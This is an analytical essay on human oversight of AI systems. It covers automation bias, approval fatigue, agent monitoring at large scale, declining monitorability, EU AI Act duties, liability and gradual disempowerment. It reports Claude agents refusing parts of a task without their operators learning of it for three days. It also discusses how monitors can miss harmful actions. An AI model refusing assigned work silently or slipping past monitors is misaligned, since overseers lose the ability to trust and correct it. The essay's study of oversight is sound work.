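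People who know little about a subject can do much worse with a model's help than the model does alone. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to almost 1,300 members of the public. Models given the scenarios directly identified a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group. Many of the people using models left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the conversation.

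The doctors' results are good evidence that AI helps doctors, but weak evidence that doctors improve AI's work. They also come from written cases, in which someone has already examined the patient and decided what to record. Such tests can't measure what a doctor adds in person, such as noticing that a patient is hiding how much they drink.

Knowledge of the field still seems to help when people direct AI rather than correct it. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people with more expertise in the subject succeeded more often, though experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. The study was observational, and experts may have brought harder problems, so their advantage could be larger than it looks.

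### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors AI advice on six cases and, for half the doctors, planted errors in the advice on three of them. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 85% among doctors who received only sound advice and 73% among those who received some flawed advice. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered checking its output.

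Overseers can also make the opposite error and override a machine that is right. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. Radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's prediction and treated it as independent of their own, although both were often based on the same features of the scan. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that assigning each case to either the AI or a radiologist would usually be better than having a radiologist work with the AI.

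Human overseers can accept an AI's bad advice or reject its good advice, and reducing one error can increase the other. If a hospital warns its doctors that the AI makes mistakes, they may catch more of them but also reject more good advice. The hospital needs doctors who can tell good advice from bad.

### How a less accurate overseer can help

An insurer might have to decide whether each of 1,000 claims is valid. The machine is right on 95% of them and a human reviewer on 80%. But the reviewer is sure about 300 claims and gets 297 of those right.

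The result depends on when the reviewer intervenes and on where the machine makes its 50 errors:

| What the reviewer does | Errors if the machine's are spread evenly | Errors if only one of the machine's is among the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides only when sure | 38 | 52 |
| Overrides at every disagreement | 200 | 200 |

In the middle column, the machine makes 15 errors on the 300 claims, and the reviewer reduces that to three. So a reviewer who is four times as likely as the machine to be wrong overall can eliminate almost a quarter of the machine's total errors. In the last column, the claims that are easy for the reviewer are also easy for the machine, and the reviewer makes the result slightly worse.

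More generally, let e be the machine's error rate on yes-or-no decisions. If the reviewer overrides a fraction a of its wrong answers and a fraction b of its right ones, overriding helps when

a × e > b × (1 − e).

If a system's error rate is 5%, a reviewer improves the result only if they are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. At 1%, they must be more than 99 times as likely. In chess, engines' mistakes probably became so rare that people could no longer pick them out, even though human players hadn't gotten worse.

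Forecasters can average human and AI forecasts instead of choosing between them. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI forecaster that was less accurate than the consensus on busy prediction markets, but combining the two was more accurate than the market consensus alone. The same arithmetic applies when the human forecast is the less accurate one.

If a person's errors are typically twice as large as the machine's and the two sets of errors are uncorrelated, the most accurate weighted average gives the person's forecast a weight of one-fifth. This reduces the average squared error by 20% compared with using the machine alone, while equal weights would increase it by 25%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight for the person is zero. A formula can also apply the right weight every time, which the radiologists did not do.

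### What constant oversight does to people

People who oversee AI agents at work have to do it all day. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review decades of research on automation and argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. Users have to keep track of the agent's plan and judge each request for permission while pursuing their own goal. After enough routine requests, many people approve without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues add that experienced programmers often assume that an agent will follow its stated plan.

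The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to step in only when something unusual has gone wrong. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) may have found a case of this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Before AI was introduced at four Polish centers, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was not a randomized trial, and the patients or workload may also have changed.

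To keep human oversight of agents effective, Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotating overseers and regular practice without AI. Their evidence that these measures work is weaker than their evidence that oversight degrades, because much of it comes from earlier kinds of automation.

### Thirty thousand agents

Anthropic's measurements of its own AI development show that people could check little of the work one action at a time. *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, a report by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site, gives the figures for August 2026. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the same time and made more than a billion decisions that month. Automated monitors blocked about one decision in 47,000.

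Approving a billion decisions at ten seconds each would take about 17,000 people working full time. The monitors blocked roughly 21,000 decisions, and about 11 people could review those at five minutes each. It is therefore feasible for people to review the blocked decisions but not every decision.

杨 notes that the block rate doesn't measure how often agents make errors or behave dangerously. A low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot. Random checks of the other decisions would help show which, but sampling is poor at finding rare errors. Even if people read 3,000 decisions and found nothing wrong, almost a million of the billion could still be harmful.

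Some failures also trigger no alarm. Anthropic disclosed one such case, according to a report carried by Webull, a brokerage that republishes financial news. Claude agents refused to do parts of a task, and their operators learned of it only through a manual review three days later.

People also slow the agents down. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer*, points out that this measure can count a person going home for the night as a bottleneck. The figure doesn't show that the waiting is wasted, or how often the human input improved the work.

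Other agents therefore now do much of the checking. According to Neely, the share of Anthropic's agent sessions spent managing other agents, writing their instructions, building monitors and checking output rose from 10% to 22% in six months.

### Monitoring is getting harder

A company that reviews only exceptions has to trust whatever selects them. This is usually a monitor, a second AI system that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls an agent *monitorable* to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable.

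AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026 and based partly on 25 expert interviews, examined how oversight might weaken as AI advances. By December, pre-release tests of new models had found signs that this was happening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One reason, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), is that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read.

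A company can't assume that a monitor that worked on last year's model will work as well on the next one. If the monitor catches less, people reviewing the flagged cases couldn't tell from those cases alone, because they would only see fewer of them. Today's monitors may still be useful, and the models aren't necessarily trying to cause harm.

### Three levels of oversight

People can approve each action, review exceptions, or set goals and keep the power to stop the system. Many people who argue about keeping "a human in the loop" don't specify which of these they mean.

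**Approving each action** is hardest to justify when the machine is better than the person and the actions are frequent. Reviewers get approval fatigue, and their few real corrections may not outweigh their mistaken ones. Approval still makes sense when a system is new, because reading everything is a good way to learn how it fails, and for rare actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a company's backups. Neely recommends fewer approval requests, a short list of actions that never go through automatically, and a second check by a different system.

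**Reviewing exceptions** has better evidence, especially from breast cancer screening. The Swedish MASAI trial split about 106,000 women into two groups. In one group, AI sorted the mammograms by risk, then two radiologists read the highest-risk scans and one read the rest. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the AI group had 44% fewer readings and 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

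The trial supports focusing human attention on the highest-risk cases. But a radiologist still looked at every scan, and the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. Missed cancers also tend to show up later, so the hospital can find out how well the sorting worked. An AI company, however, may never learn about a harmful action that its monitors missed.

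**Setting goals and keeping the power to stop** requires far fewer decisions, so 30,000 agents need not overwhelm the people in charge. We can learn little about this level of oversight from experiments on accuracy, because most of them fix the goal in advance and score each answer. Its main weakness is that people can only stop what they notice, as the three-day delay at Anthropic illustrates, so it depends on monitoring, random checks and reports from people outside the company. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its proposal for public measurements of AI development.

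When a capable machine does routine work, the evidence favors having people review exceptions, with random checks and the power to stop the machine as a backup. Where people are still more accurate than the machine, or see things it can't, there is a good case for involving them in individual decisions.

### Authority without greater accuracy

People may have good reason to keep authority over machines that are more accurate than they are. A test score shows how often a system was right on cases like those in the test, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the system would pursue the right goal in a new situation. A fault shared by 30,000 copies of one model could also do harm in many places at once. Kaplan similarly argues that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, because it is so uncertain whether AI systems will do what people intend.

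Human overseers can be worth having even if most of their decisions to stop the agents are wrong. If they wrongly shut the agents down for one day a year, they lose a day's work. That loss is worthwhile if the same power to stop the agents removes a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would lose more than 100 days' work.

Another reason to keep humans involved is that some choices belong to the people they affect, however accurate the machine is. A machine might predict better than any doctor how long a patient will live with and without chemotherapy, but it is still for the patient to decide whether three more months are worth the side effects.

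Neither reason justifies letting people overrule a better machine whenever they disagree with it. If a doctor's overrides cause 12 extra wrong diagnoses in every 1,000, the doctor's authority harms patients. An approver who can't follow what the agents are doing has authority only in name, and may be blamed for decisions that nobody really made. The case for human authority is strongest when it covers what machines are for, what they may never do and when they must stop. Few people are needed to exercise this authority, but they have to understand the work well enough to know when to intervene, which they may not learn if machines do all of it.

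## Work kept for people by law, liability and preference

People can keep a job that a machine does better. A law may reserve the job for a person, a company may want someone who can be held responsible for mistakes, or customers may prefer a human. These reasons can remain however much machines improve, but they often require less human work than they seem to, and governments, companies and customers can change their minds.

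### The EU's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the Act's rule on human oversight, companies must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to:

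- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- ignore or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all
- bring the system to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

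Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it. Under the article, a bank could let an AI system decide thousands of loan applications while a few trained employees watched for problems, though other laws may require more.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to start enforcing them for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless.

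### Roles that only a person can fill

Some rules reserve a particular act or position for people:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| EU rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd | At least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it |
| US rule on tissue pathology reports | A qualified individual, usually a licensed physician, signs the report |
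| Delaware rule on corporate boards | Every director is a human being |

The EU's two-person rule does not apply to police, border or asylum authorities where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 26 still bars police from taking a decision that harms someone's legal position solely because a system matched that person to recorded footage.

The Delaware rule matters because most large US companies are incorporated in the state. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites it as one way ordinary company law assumes that people are in charge.

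How much work a rule creates depends on whether it covers every decision or only the organization as a whole. Suppose a football stadium uses face recognition to look for banned fans, and the system flags 300 faces on a busy day. If two people each spend two minutes checking each one, the rule creates 20 hours of work. A Delaware company, by contrast, can meet the directorship rule with a single director, even if it runs 30,000 AI agents. The director has a legal duty to look after the company's interests, but could leave almost all the analysis to machines.

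The pathology rule requires the person who authorizes an electronic signature to have made the diagnosis. This keeps more work for people than requiring only a signature, since one pathologist could then sign hundreds of machine-made diagnoses a day.

### Britain's call for human control

On November 30, 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems." *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a plan to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. Under the compact, people would have to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers would have to disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they manage those risks. Governments would also try to keep AI from people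 who would misuse it.

Andy Burnham worried mainly about AI building better AI without human direction, not about job losses. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which he reads from a letter by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute wrote that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, but that it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go.

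The compact could therefore succeed without keeping many people in work, since a small group can hold the power to stop a system. It is also only a proposal, and its effect would depend on details that governments have yet to settle, such as who must be able to stop which systems and what happens to a country that ignores the rules. The institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

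### Who answers for harm

When a product or service injures someone, liability law is meant to compensate the victim and give somebody a reason to prevent further injuries. Today's AI systems have no assets a court could seize and no careers to lose, so the court has to look for a person or company to hold liable.

Arbel and colleagues think it will often be difficult to identify the person responsible for an AI's action. In one of their invented cases, a household asks an AI agent to improve its slow internet connection, and the agent enlists other agents from several companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues want the law to tie every action by an AI to an identifiable human, much as banks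 must know who their customers are.

A person held liable for an AI system's action would not have to take part in it. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation" that people own but AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and pay damages. Each official action would need a digital certificate unique to the corporation, so a court could trace the action to the owners. The owners could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Apart from this liability, their essential role would be to own the company and give the certificate to an AI manager.

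Company liability can replace a named person as a source of compensation if the company has enough money, but it deters less when the company has little to lose. Suppose an AI-run company with $1 million in assets can save $50,000 a year by skipping a safety test. Skipping it adds a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the company can lose only its $1 million, so its own expected loss is $1,000 a year, less than the $50,000 it saves.

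Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the insurer had to cover the full $100 million and knew about the missing test, it would charge about $100,000 more a year, and the company would do better to run the test. The insurer might not care whether a person ran it, and would require human overseers only if they reduced claims by more than they cost.

Insurance and company liability can't fully replace personal punishment. A surgeon who operates while drunk can lose a license or go to prison, and many victims would not regard an insurer's payment as justice. This is a good reason to hold a named person responsible, provided that person could have prevented the harm. Appointing someone who can't understand or stop the machine would only give the company someone to blame. Liability is therefore more likely to keep a few people in charge of dangerous operations than to keep many people doing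 routine work.

### What buyers pay people for

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the economist Alex Imas described a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. Imas's *What will be scarce?* includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and handmade goods in this sector. Imas expects spending and jobs to move there as machines make everything else cheap.

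Imas gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. The company's chief executive said customers were staying longer because of handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats. A machine could wash ceramic cups, so the case is stronger evidence that customers like a pleasant café than that they will pay for a human barista.

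In experiments, Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical product after learning that a randomly chosen group would be unable to buy it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone. This is evidence that people value having what others can't, but it doesn't show that they prefer human work.

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested how that taste applies to AI-made work by asking people to bid for art prints. They bid 44% more for a human-made print when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, and 21% more for an AI-generated print. Imas and Mandel conclude that buyers see AI-made work as something anyone could reproduce, whatever the seller promises.

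The maker's identity probably matters most in art, so the prints are weak evidence of how much extra people would pay for a human nurse or accountant. A parent might want a human teacher because the child needs someone to look up to, but might accept a machine if the child learned twice as much from it.

Imas also cites spending by rich households. In the United States in 2022, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas estimates that the more relational parts of the economy employ nearly 50 million Americans.

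That figure shows how many jobs a preference for people might protect, not how many it already protects. Hospitals employ nurses today mainly because no machine can do the whole job. We will not learn how many patients would pay extra for a human nurse until a machine can offer equally good care for less.

### How a small human sector could grow

Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, although Americans eat more. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and spending moved to other things. Something similar could happen to everything machines make.

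Suppose an economy has 100 workers on equal pay. Ninety make goods and ten provide personal services, such as teaching and care, so services account for 10% of spending. New machines then make each goods worker ten times as productive, and the price of goods falls by 90%. Service workers are no more productive than before. The table shows what happens if everyone keeps working:

| Goods that households buy, relative to before | Goods workers | Service workers | Services' share of spending |
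|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount | 9 | 91 | 91% |
| 3 times as much | 27 | 73 | 73% |
| 6 times as much | 54 | 46 | 46% |
| 10 times as much | 90 | 10 | 10% |

If households want three times as many goods, services rise from 10% to 73% of total spending, and people receive 7.3 times as much teaching and care. If they want ten times as many goods, the service sector does not grow.

Imas expects an outcome closer to those in the upper rows of the table. In an influential study of structural change, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attribute more than three-quarters of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices. Imas adds that the desire for status is hard to satisfy because there is always someone else to outdo.

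A commenter on Imas's essay, evidently Philip Trammell, replies that technology also creates new things to buy. Since the Dark Ages, the rich have probably spent a larger share of their money on human performers than the poor have. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet they spend almost nothing on them, presumably because films, recordings and games were invented. Billionaires' purchases today may therefore be weak evidence of what ordinary people will buy once they are equally rich.

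This is a serious objection to long-range predictions, because every new machine-made product moves the economy toward the bottom row. It matters less for predictions of a decade or two, when most products on sale will still be familiar. Performers are also easy for machines to replace, since one recording can serve millions of listeners, while a kindergarten teacher can look after only so many children.

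The example also assumes that workers still have wages to spend. If machines made all the goods without workers, the income from goods would go to the machines' owners. Service jobs would then depend on what the owners bought, or on what governments taxed and paid out. Imas accepts that labor's total share of income may fall, but argues that it would remain substantial. Imas also warns that poorer countries, which have grown by making goods for rich ones, could have a much harder transition.

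### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Laws that protect human work last only while people have enough influence to keep them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose that influence without a sudden AI takeover. They say that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. As AI replaces human work and thinking, that need weakens, and voting and consumer choice may not make up for the loss.

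The process would begin with competition between firms. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes how rivals could force companies that would rather keep their employees to replace them. Suppose two lenders use the same AI system, and one also pays a person $20 to review each application. If the review saves that lender $25 in bad loans, it will keep the reviewer. If the review mostly helps applicants who would otherwise be unfairly refused, the lender bears a cost that its rival avoids, and it will have to charge more, earn less or drop the review.

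Governments depend on people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that ignores its citizens risks strikes, unpaid taxes and an army that won't obey. If machines produced most of the tax revenue and did most of the state's work, those risks would shrink. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, compares such governments to states that are funded by oil and have less reason to look after their people. It recommends introducing the tax before governments lose the incentive to do so.

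Oil states are an imperfect comparison. Saudi Arabia spends heavily on its citizens but gives them little say in government, which shows that people can live comfortably without much political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so oil money doesn't make disempowerment inevitable.

The losses could reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers could spend some of their profits lobbying against laws that require human workers. Governments competing for AI investment might agree to repeal those laws, and people who grew up with AI-made entertainment and advice might not object. Elections could continue while officials relied on AI for nearly everything they did, leaving voters with little power.

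### Objections to the argument

In some scenarios, each loss of human influence leads to another. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out organized resistance. People have fought over new technologies, and fear of a change can alter events before the change arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. People who expect AI to take their jobs or their political power may likewise strike, protest or elect governments that restrict it.

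Burnham's call for human control is an early example of such a reaction. Reactions like this make it less likely that people will lose power without resisting, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Timing matters because a strike is a much stronger threat while employers still need the strikers.

The critical essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent, so AI that reliably pursued their interests might give them more effective control over their lives. It also suggests that people could deal with problems as they appeared.

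This argument is persuasive for decisions that people can reverse. A city that lets AI manage its traffic lights can go back to the old system if residents dislike the results. The argument is less persuasive if each step makes the next one harder to undo, for example because nobody remembers how to run the old system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions and still keep the power to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. Surviving humans would be permanently disempowered only if they lost that power and had no realistic way to get it back.

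People who lost their wages might own shares in the companies that replaced them and use AI advisers to defend their interests. That would help those with shares, but they would depend more on the government to protect their property. If nobody pays for human work, people who lose their investments can't earn more money the way a worker who loses a pension can.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest as a warning about incentives. They identify real pressures on firms and governments, but they don't show how strong those pressures will be compared with votes, protests and most people's wish to stay in charge.

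### How a required person becomes a formality

A human overseer could end up with a legal power that nobody expects them to use, like the British monarch, who must approve every act of Parliament. No monarch has refused since 1708. The monarch's power is meant to go unused, but leaving an overseer's power unused defeats its purpose if they are supposed to prevent wrongful arrests or unfair loan refusals.

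Human oversight becomes a formality when overseers have too little time. If one employee has to approve 1,000 loan decisions in an eight-hour day, each gets less than 29 seconds. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the lender needs 21 people. For loan decisions, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum time or number of overseers, though a court might decide that the "necessary support" required by Article 26 includes enough time to check each decision.

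Overseers also need information beyond the machine's recommendation. A loan reviewer who sees only a score and the word "refuse" can do little except agree. The same is true of a second reviewer who sees only the first one's answer. Suppose two people check each face-recognition match, and each wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of false matches get past both, compared with 10% if the second person copies the first. This is a good reason for the EU rule's requirement of separate checks.

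An overseer's formal power to refuse can be worthless in practice. When an overseer stops a system, the accounts show the delay but not the harm prevented. If the employer counts every refusal against overseers, they will soon refuse very rarely. One remedy is to let a refusal stand unless a senior manager overrules it in writing and takes responsibility for the result.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an overseer is doing anything. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often assume an organizational chart proves human oversight. A high approval rate doesn't show whether overseers are checking carefully, since a good system deserves one. A regulator could learn more by requiring companies to mix known errors into the overseers' work and count how many they catch. The share caught would show whether the overseers are a real safeguard or a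 formality.

All of this costs money, so a careful company needs rules that bind its competitors too. The EU's transition rules don't bind all competitors equally. A lender whose AI system is already on the market in November 2027 can avoid the oversight duty until the system's design changes significantly, while a rival that adopts a new system two months later has to comply at once. The exemption also gives companies a reason to keep using old systems.

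Rules that keep work for people are easier to maintain for local services than for work that can move to another country. A software company can shift its operations to a country that doesn't require human review, which is why international agreements like the one Burnham wants matter most for AI development itself. But every laboratory that tests American patients' tissue has to follow the US signature rule, so none can undercut the others by doing without a pathologist.
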